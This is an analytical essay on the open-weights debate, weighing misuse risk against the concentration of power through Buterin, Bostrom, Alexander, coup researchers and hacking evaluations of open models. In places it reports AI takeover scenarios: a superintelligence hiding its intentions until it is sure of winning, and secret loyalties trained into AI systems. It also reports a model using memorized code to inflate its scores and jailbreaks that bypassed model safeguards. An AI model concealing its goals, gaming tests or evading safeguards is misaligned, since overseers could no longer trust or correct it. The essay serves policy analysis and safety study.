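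These doubts separate Buterin from people who want acceleration of every kind. He debated one of them, Guillaume Verdon, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast episode that the investment firm a16z posted in April 2026. Verdon founded the start-up Extropic and promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. In a16z crypto's notes to the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, the hosts describe d/acc as accelerating more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. That summary omits attacks by individuals, which are central to Buterin's essays. Buterin had written in 2025 that decentralized acceleration without defence might prevent a dictatorship by whichever group its supporters fear, but that in a world where attack is easy, it would still allow a catastrophe or a different dictator.

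Buterin is just as opposed to halting progress. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025) recounts a discussion at the University of California, Berkeley, where he told Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, and the audience that he didn't want a world that tries to prevent problems by stagnating. In a February 2026 post, quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he said his approach meant "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". Stagnation is thus a third harm he wants to avoid. In the formula it belongs in B, the ordinary benefits, which restriction would delay or prevent.

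By December 2026 Buterin was also criticizing what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded labs would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he thinks this could centralize decisions about advanced AI and deepen mistrust. He argued instead for wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight models, and suggested splitting models' weights, presumably so that nobody holds a complete copy.

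### If the defences come too late

AI safety researchers told Buterin that d/acc would be a good plan if the world had fifty years, but that superintelligence might arrive in about six. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. His 2025 reply included legal liability and a temporary cut in computing power as fallback measures.

Buterin would prefer to let victims sue users, since users decide what an AI does. But users can be poor or anonymous, so he would also consider making companies that offer a model as a service, or the model's developer, liable. He even suggests holding owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over during an attack. A company with badly protected servers might then owe damages if an AI used them to attack a hospital, which would give the company a reason to secure them beforehand. Ordinary courts could apply these rules without anyone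 monitoring every user.

Buterin's legal proposals would do less about open models than about closed ones. He accepts that suing service providers would achieve little if the most powerful models were open, but he thinks those models will probably be closed. He therefore sets aside open models, the case that matters most in the dispute over release. He also suggests a legal "tax" on control, which would require people who keep control of what they build to use part of that control for public purposes. People who give up control would be exempt, so a developer could escape the duty by publishing a dangerous model.

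If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. His most detailed version would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each issue a digital signature every week.
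3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The signatures work for every machine or none, so nobody can authorize one country's machines and shut down another's.

This would need a lot of central authority. Governments would have to force manufacturers to install the chips, inspectors would have to look for cheating, and any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. But none of them could use the system to stop a rival's machines while keeping its own running, so it would be much less useful to a would-be dictator than exclusive access to the best AI. Buterin contrasts this plan with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the AI race and then essentially force China to accept limits. He considers that risky and would rather limit everyone equally.

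Buterin himself had made a case against this kind of infrastructure a year earlier. When Wiblin suggested that the two sides disagreed about little, Buterin said somebody could answer that a pause would require something like a global government, and that people would then try to seize its power for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. His all-or-nothing signatures make it hard to exempt a favoured army, but they don't prevent officials from extending a two-year pause to twenty years. He describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps.

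A pause also wouldn't recall published weights. It would make training the next model harder and deny attackers the use of large data centres. Someone with a small dangerous model on a home computer could keep running it, because the system is designed to exempt consumer hardware.

### A dangerous model, with the defence two years away

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would help a small group make a deadly virus. The air filters and rapid vaccines that could contain the virus will be ready in two years. The developer can publish the weights now, or wait for the defences and meanwhile share the model only with its own government.

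Again with invented numbers, suppose publishing early adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a misuse catastrophe for every year without defences. Waiting adds 0.1 points to the chance of tyranny in the first year, and the added risk doubles each year after that. The doubling reflects Buterin's worry that a small lead in AI could keep growing. Once the defences work, publishing is safe. Ignoring ordinary benefits, the choice depends on how long the defences take:

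| Years until the defences work | Misuse risk avoided by waiting | Tyranny risk added by waiting | Break-even ratio for publishing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 5 |
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 0.8 |

If the defences are two years away, someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as the misuse catastrophe should wait to publish, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad should publish now. They still have to rank the two harms. d/acc can shorten the period when the ranking matters, but it can't help them decide during that time.

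The developer also doesn't know whether two years will turn into five. Buterin complained in the interview that hardly anyone was installing equipment to clean indoor air, even though experts agree that cleaner air is valuable. His historical examples of technology solving its own problems, such as the fall in air pollution, took decades. People could live with smog during that time, but a virus could kill millions before enough filters were installed.

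Buterin has since backed one way to avoid part of the choice. In October 2026 he supported Moonshot's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he said the world needed as much time as possible to repair old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks came. He considers discriminating between uses much less serious than discriminating between users. He fears a society where people's credentials and nationality determine which models they may use.

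Leaving out a skill limits everyone equally, and people still get the rest of the model. But somebody with the right data and enough computing power could train the skill back in. Defenders also lose the skill, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit it. They would then depend on closed models for their best tools. A joint British and American government evaluation found that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, against an average of 76.2% for leading closed American models. That gap suggests how far behind a defender who relied on open models could be, though it doesn't measure how well the omission worked in Kimi 3.1.

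The developer could instead give the full model to defenders first. Wiblin raised a version of this for cybersecurity, in which friendly experts would find flaws and let others fix them before attackers had the same tools. But someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and Buterin wants to avoid discriminating between users in this way.

The best reply for d/acc is that restriction can't solve the problem either. Other developers will eventually build an equally dangerous model, or somebody will steal the first one, so keeping it private only delays the danger. The delay is useful mainly if people use it to build defences. iProUP reports that Buterin has committed $40 million to secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, and that he described himself in September as betting about 90% of his net worth on AI ultimately helping defenders of cryptocurrency. People can pay for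 air filters now whether they think a pandemic or tyranny would be the worst outcome, and if they start early enough, the filters may be ready before the dangerous model is.

A supporter of d/acc could also accept the two-year wait if it bound every developer and ended on a fixed date. Buterin's support for a temporary pause shows that he doesn't oppose all restrictions. But if the defences were late, the model would still come out on the fixed date, before anyone could stop the virus. Letting an official or the developer postpone the release would avoid this, but it would give them the open-ended power that Buterin distrusts, and a developer that profits from having the only copy would have a reason to keep postponing.

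## Safety researchers: misuse, AI takeover and the chance to recover

Safety researchers rank these risks differently. Some write mainly about misuse and others about coups, and many fear loss of control more than either. They also disagree about how much warning each disaster would give, and their views on this often explain their position on open weights better than how bad they think each disaster would be.

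Buterin plans to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom still supports it, but doubts that it is enough when a defence is much harder to invent than the weapon.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks people have been lucky not to draw one yet, and that they can't uninvent a technology once they have it.

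Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this in the 1930s might ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why, and spies and careless employees would leak the secret. After bombs had destroyed several cities, the authorities would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

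Misuse leads to tyranny here, as in Buterin's argument, so even someone who considers tyranny the worst outcome has a reason to prevent the attacks. Bostrom's general argument goes as follows:

1. Technology may eventually let individuals or small groups kill on an enormous scale.
2. A few people would do so even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. The threat of punishment won't deter them, so the police would have to stop nearly every attempt before it happened.
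4. One country that refused to do this could endanger all the others, so some global authority would have to make it comply.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group of willing attackers, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Reducing their number would help surprisingly little. Suppose a new technology would devastate civilization if enough people chose to use it. The number needed is between one and 100,000, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain it. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the new count and the old one. That interval is 0.3 of a tenfold range, out of five, so the risk falls by about 6 percentage points. Bostrom's own estimate is a reduction of 5% or 10%. This is a problem for advocates of open weights who would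 rather punish misuse than limit release, because penalties that deterred half of all would-be mass murderers might hardly change the risk.

One proposal in Bostrom's paper, which isn't about open weights, closely resembles a closed model. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't buy their own machines. He presents such targeted measures as partial protection, and thinks only surveillance and global governance would protect against most black balls, including ones nobody has foreseen.

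### How Bostrom weighs tyranny

Bostrom counts a disaster as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He chose that threshold so that the harms would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He writes that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would presumably want much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. By this reasoning, regional destruction is worse than heavy surveillance, but a heavily watched society isn't necessarily a tyranny.

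In Nick Bostrom's most extreme example, everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. Even if governments built the system and left it off, it would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

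Bostrom writes that it might be worth accepting some extra risk of totalitarianism in exchange for protection against mass destruction. He also thinks a system designed carefully in calm times might keep a government from building a worse one in a panic, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. But he says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world government, which he considers well known, and he reaches no overall verdict.

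His ranking of tyranny against mass killing is therefore unclear. In the same paper, he uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, while a pandemic that killed 15% of people and left the rest free to rebuild probably wouldn't. A reader could accept his whole argument and still think permanent tyranny is worse than mass killing.

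Limiting the release of a few dangerous models would be a mild measure compared with mass surveillance. A government that could stop every attack by watching everyone could let people download any model, so someone who fears surveillance might prefer to restrict the models.

### Limits on release

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for such limits in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open source had brought large net benefits in most software and AI, and that it helps decentralize control. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers shouldn't publish such models, at least at first.

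Seger and colleagues also looked for other ways to get the benefits, such as giving outside researchers access without publishing the weights. If other measures can spread control nearly as well, release removes little additional risk of tyranny. The term dc in the break-even ratio is then small, and tyranny has to be many times worse than a misuse catastrophe to justify publication. Seger and colleagues can therefore recommend restriction without ranking misuse as the worse harm.

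Özcan and colleagues applied the same caution by proposing a system of tiers, in which a developer earns more openness by demonstrating more safety. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts its medical data. Under a stricter arrangement, researchers would experiment with the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, without receiving the weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

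Common thresholds matter because one company's caution achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on overall benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed tests for weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest.

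The middle tier is the weakest because a dishonest or careless researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, and the model is then effectively public. UK Biobank faces a similar risk with its data, but leaked medical records don't help anyone make a virus. A sandbox is safer because the researcher never gets a copy of the weights.

Özcan and colleagues recognize that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They suggest this may still be the safest course, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts from many countries agree. They acknowledge this cost of concentration, but their tiers, like Amodei's tests, don't measure how much power a closed model gives its owner. They put the burden of proof on the developer and don't rank tyranny against misuse.

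### Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worries about AI takeover, nevertheless declines to campaign against open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he writes that most AI safety organizations have also stayed quietly neutral. A few have proposed policies that would be incompatible with open weights, but they treat this as collateral damage. His argument has five steps:

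1. The public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly once one has happened. He cites 9/11, Covid and the attack on Hugging Face.
2. Safety advocates have limited political influence. They should spend it on preventive measures only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster, which he calls the "first foreshock", would be too late.
3. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. There would be no foreshock, and the research needed to stop it could take years, so that work has to start now.
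4. Criminals with open models would cause smaller disasters first, and governments would respond before the damage became catastrophic.
5. Safety advocates should therefore say honestly what they expect from open weights but not fight to restrict them.

He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage and some lawsuits, followed by a panic and a ban. He doesn't think a government would let the internet collapse.

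He finds bioterrorism scarier but notes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects the government to ban everything after that.

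Alexander ranks dangers by whether people will get a chance to correct their mistakes. His ranking is about where advocates should use their influence, not how severe each danger is. He doesn't compare the number of deaths in a takeover with the number in a pandemic, and he could think the two equally terrible while putting all his effort into preventing a takeover.

Even his top concern gives him little reason to restrict open weights. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, so amateurs with open models aren't undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies find one, he expects their models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give people time to prepare with the help of stronger AI.

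He also takes centralization seriously, and writes that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". The other ways to avoid serfdom are fewer and harder, so he thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that their approach works, though he expects it to fail eventually. He doesn't say whether serfdom would be worse than an engineered pandemic, and he doesn't need to, because his policy is to wait.

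### When the warning might not come

Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that people might not attempt any attacks between when AI makes bioterrorism twice as effective and when it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first attack would be catastrophic.

The size of this risk depends on how often people attempt attacks and how long that period lasts. If attempts happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is the number of attempts per year and t is the length of the period in years. With invented rates, the chances of getting no warning are:

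| Attempts with AI help per year | Period of 3 months | Period of 1 year | Period of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 88% | 61% | 22% |
| One | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| Four | 37% | 2% | Almost 0% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the world down the table. If not, he thinks hacking alone will get people's attention. The first reply is plausible but doesn't help much if the period lasts only three months. The table also assumes that investigators notice every attempt and find out that AI helped. As for the second, a wave of hacking might lead governments to restrict AI's hacking skills and leave its biological ones alone.

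A ban also wouldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The remaining danger depends on the most dangerous model downloaded before the ban, which could be much stronger than the one used in the first attack. Going from twice as deadly to about a thousand times as deadly takes nine doublings. Suppose the first attacker uses a year-old model that makes the attack twice as deadly. If that multiplier doubles every four months, the newest open models would make an attack 16 times as deadly, and Alexander's plan might still work. If it doubles every month, the multiplier would be far past a thousand, and the ban would come too late.

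Bostrom anticipated the plan to wait for an alarm and thought it unwise, because a scientist might publish a discovery one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, leaving hours or days to respond. He also points out that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still haven't removed the threat. That is some evidence against Alexander's view of politics, though it is probably easier for a government to ban a type of software at home than to disarm when it faces a rival. But a national ban wouldn't stop releases from China, where Alexander says the best open models come from.

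Bostrom and Alexander agree that a shocked public would accept drastic measures. Bostrom imagines that if a few great cities were destroyed, people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Alexander takes the expected panic as a reason to wait, because he thinks it will stop the misuse, while Bostrom wants to prepare early because the institutions a government builds in a panic may be the most oppressive. Bostrom's worry is a serious one for anyone who fears tyranny as well as misuse, since Alexander's plan relies on an overreaction.

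### Loss of control in open models

Alexander is confident that closed models can contain dangerous open ones, but people who worry about AI takeover disagree about this. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, argues that even perfect control of Claude by Anthropic would do nothing about open models used by people who take no precautions. Some users might deliberately let an AI act on its own. On this view, releasing a sufficiently capable model increases the risk of loss of control as well as misuse.

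The post's author had put this objection to Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies and governments race to build superintelligence. The scenario hardly mentions open models. Kokotajlo replied that by the time an open model matched the dangerous closed models of early 2027, an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. It would probably discover terrorists building a bioweapon, and it would know how to limit the damage if they succeeded. He said he wasn't confident in this.

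*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, by the same author, asks how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning a year later, when anyone might have one. The answer depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute abilities or its abilities compared with other models. A rogue AI that wants to seize power has to beat whatever defends against it, so being a year behind the best models could make it harmless if progress is fast enough. But an old model that can design a deadly virus stays dangerous until someone uses better models to build defences, because people's immune systems don't improve when AI does.

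One commenter in that discussion defended the scenario on other grounds, saying that few groups want to make such a virus. The commenter would be much more concerned if they learned of, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise an AI could supply. Intelligence agencies could help check this claim about probability.

Kokotajlo's answer also carries a political risk, because superintelligent AI that can find any terrorist with a laptop can also find any dissident. The two posts argue that it would amount to a lighter version of Bostrom's surveillance system, and express doubt that governments could agree on it or build it in time. Still, the posts describe open software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods and don't support regulating open models today. They call for a search for alternatives while the risks are still manageable.

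### Researchers who study coups

Other safety researchers worry about the people who would control that army of superintelligences. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
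- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have AI workers build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of these might eventually run military robots.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have AI far better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone else's.

Fear of misuse contributes to the third danger. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep their most powerful systems from the public for safety reasons, while executives might demand unrestricted access for themselves. A government might also merge the leading AI projects into one to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. Withholding systems and merging projects could each reduce misuse, but would leave fewer people able to stop a coup.

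They don't conclude that everyone should have everything. Making all capabilities public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, they write, but some are too dangerous for that. Their recommendations vary with the capability:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | Ideally the public; otherwise many parties, including employees, auditors and the executive and legislative branches of government |
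| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then wider groups |
| Automated AI research | The company's employees and its auditors |
| Military research | Not the general public; several government bodies should oversee it |

They strongly recommend against leaving a dangerous capability with a single actor. They also want governments to avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does create a single project, they say several public bodies should oversee it, and no one person should be able to decide too much alone.

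These recommendations are about who may use a capability, and a company can let auditors or opposition politicians use a model without publishing its weights. Publishing them would prevent exclusive access, but Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and anyone who has the weights can train that refusal away. A more recent post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, warns that once open models can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, it will take fewer people to disrupt a country's politics. Open weights could therefore make a coup harder for company executives but easier for a small group of outsiders.

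An example with invented numbers shows why sharing with several parties can appeal to people with very different rankings:

| Who can use a dangerous capability | Chance of a coup | Chance of a misuse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 2% | 0.1% |
| Ten independent bodies | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Going from one leader to ten bodies adds 0.1 percentage points of misuse risk and removes 1.6 points of coup risk, so it is worthwhile if tyranny is more than about 0.06 times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. Going from ten bodies to everyone adds 1.3 points of misuse risk and removes 0.1 points of coup risk, so tyranny would have to be more than 13 times as bad. Most people whose severity ratio falls between those figures should stop at ten. This result assumes that a few independent bodies provide nearly all the protection against a coup. Ten bodies that all answered to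 the same president might provide very little.

*AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the report, describes the risk as "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". This compares coups with loss of control but not with pandemics. "Importance" could also combine severity with probability, and neglect is a reason to work on a problem, whatever its size. The report does suggest why its authors consider the outcome so severe. Like Buterin, they fear that a ruler who took power this way might keep it indefinitely. If the country had a large enough lead in AI, the ruler might also gain control of the rest of the world.

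Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup could also lead to AI takeover, if the plotter seizes power with AI systems that only appear loyal and those systems then take power for themselves. In that case, checks on the people who control AI would reduce both risks.

### Bengio on both dangers

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, also worries about both the misuse of powerful AI and its control by a few people. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, whose January 2025 edition had contributors from 30 countries and, according to Özcan and colleagues, a chapter on the risks of open-weight models. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't rank the three risks or mention tyranny.

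In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories that would develop defences against dangerous AI. Several countries would govern the network together, so that no single company or government controlled the results. He accepts that some AI work should be limited to a small number of institutions, and tries to make them accountable to one another.

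The laboratories in Bengio's network would have to be independent in practice as well as formally. Davidson and colleagues warn that buying military AI from several suppliers offers little protection if they all build on one project's models, because a secret loyalty in those models could spread to every supplier's systems. Bengio's laboratories would have the same weakness if they all started from the same model.

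## Claims that one release policy reduces both harms, and the evidence

Some people on each side of this dispute say their preferred policy reduces the risk of both tyranny and a misuse catastrophe. Advocates of open weights argue that publishing a model spreads power and helps defenders. Some critics argue that release will cause disasters and that governments will respond with surveillance or dictatorship. If either side is right, choosing a release policy doesn't require deciding which outcome is worse.

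The claim that releasing a model's weights reduces both centralization and misuse conflicts with the claim that it increases both. The two can't be true of the same model at the same time, and both could be false, because release might lower one risk and raise the other. They could also be true of different models. Releasing a model that writes good software might reduce both risks, while releasing one that designs viruses might increase both.

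### How openness could reduce both harms

The advocates' argument runs as follows:

1. A developer publishes the weights of a capable model.
2. Small security teams, universities and volunteers can use it without anyone's permission.
3. They find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, so misuse does less damage.
4. Customers depend less on a few companies, which therefore have less power over them.

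The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, made both parts of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. The company said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

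The weakest step is the claim that defenders will be faster, because attackers can download the same model. The claim about power is stronger but narrower. A business that can leave its supplier is harder to exploit, but open weights don't give anyone the data centres, police or armies that a tyrant would use.

### How restriction could protect freedom

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter he wrote soon after the July industry letter, argues that withholding dangerous models will leave people freer. His reasoning has four steps:

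1. Developers publish the weights of sufficiently advanced models, and users remove the safeguards.
2. People misuse the models and cause small disasters.
3. Governments don't respond in earnest until something catastrophic happens, or at least until people get badly hurt.
4. Nobody can recall the weights by then, so either humans lose control of AI or the people who keep control use it to restrict everyone else.

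He expects some degree of constant surveillance at best, and an "authoritarian dystopia" at worst. He thinks not releasing the model "would have kept everyone a lot more free". He doesn't say this about every open model, and he admits that models have had to become more capable than he expected before release was dangerous.

Buterin and Bostrom also think that misuse can lead to tyranny, but Mowshowitz uses the idea to argue directly against publishing weights. His most doubtful claim is that a disaster would lead to lasting repression. A government could respond to a wave of hacking by making companies repair their software. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. As Mowshowitz points out, the bill exempts open models, which can't have a kill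 switch. It contains nothing like mass surveillance. But nobody died in that attack, and voters might accept much harsher measures after a pandemic.

He could answer that a mild response won't work once the weights are public, because the police would have to find everyone who runs a dangerous copy. That seems right for a model that lets one person kill millions. The argument is less convincing for a model that helps criminals break into companies' computers, since better security would reduce the damage without searches of private computers.

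Restriction also leaves the strongest models with a few companies and governments, a political harm that his argument omits. It reduces the overall risk of tyranny only if avoiding disasters prevents more tyranny than concentrating power causes.

The invented example used earlier shows how demanding this is. Release added 1 percentage point to the chance of a misuse catastrophe and removed 0.5 points from the chance of tyranny. Suppose that one in ten of the added catastrophes leads to lasting tyranny. Release then adds back 0.1 points of tyranny risk, so the net reduction is 0.4 points and the break-even ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. Restriction would reduce both risks only if more than half of the added catastrophes led to tyranny. Mowshowitz's argument can make restriction more attractive even if it is far from showing that restriction reduces both risks.

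The argument also assumes that restriction works. If Chinese developers publish equally dangerous models anyway, an American restriction prevents few disasters but still reduces the number of American organizations with access to powerful AI.

### Asawa and Gonzalez's third path

In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between control by a few private labs and unrestricted release. They consider fears of both misuse and centralization legitimate.

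They object to relying on the labs because the companies with the best evidence about danger also benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Outside evaluators don't solve this, because the labs decide which evaluators get access, what they may study and how much they may publish. Policymakers then have to rely on expertise that exists almost entirely inside the companies they regulate.

Asawa and Gonzalez don't think open weights are enough either. Weak open models are fairly safe but don't reduce the leading labs' power. Strong ones cost more to train than academics can afford, and Asawa and Gonzalez expected governments to reject them, since Washington was already restricting Mythos-class models that had safeguards. That prediction has not held up so far. Officials reportedly exempted open-weight models from the voluntary review programme, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

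Asawa and Gonzalez propose new non-profit institutions that would do frontier AI research, train independent experts and advise governments. Governments, companies and philanthropists would guarantee permanent funding so that the institutions wouldn't have to become businesses, as some of today's labs did. Trusted researchers could examine a model's internal workings without anyone publishing its weights. Mowshowitz also favors such access for dangerous models, though he warns that the weights could leak.

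Such institutions might reduce both dangers compared with leaving everything to private labs. But they would spread knowledge about AI more than the use of it. A regulator would get better advice, though a dissident or a small company would still need permission to use the best models. Asawa and Gonzalez present their essay as a sketch, and nobody has tested such an institution at the scale they want.

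### Tests of hacking ability

Whether release increases misuse depends partly on how soon open models acquire dangerous skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for hacking in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI used two kinds of test. The 70 narrow tasks covered separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They ranged in difficulty from problems for technical people with little security experience to problems for security specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The other tests, called cyber ranges, were simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", had 32 steps and about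 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in its own tests, rating GLM-5.2's hacking skills close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

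The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus may not need the better model, at least when failed attempts have no consequences. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the models probably did better there than they would against a well-run company.

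AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Less than three months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said an open model had matched it. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic was considering selling shares to the public. Anthropic also chose the tests, including one of its own.

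Other organizations had less reason to exaggerate. CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September, and according to Fasano and colleagues it also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware give the figures for Anthropic's tests. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* gives Irregular's results for closed models.

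| Test and tester | What the model had to do | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | Build a working attack on part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Binary Exploitation, run by Anthropic | Take full control of a program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out an attack through several dependent stages | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |

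GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building individual attacks, and the small difference on ExploitBench could be chance. But it was far behind leading closed models at completing a whole operation, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the scenarios differed. AISI had found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which was further behind on long attacks than on separate tasks. Anthropic's claim that Mythos-like abilities have arrived is therefore well supported for the important skill of building individual attacks, but not for everything an attacker would need.

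Irregular also found a problem with tests that use publicly available code. In a separate test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular's researchers examined. Having memorized the correct program could make the planted flaw easier to spot. Help Net Security reports that closed models do this too, so memorization may inflate scores for both open and closed models.

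The difference in safeguards is larger than the difference in skill. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but someone running a private copy can leave them out.

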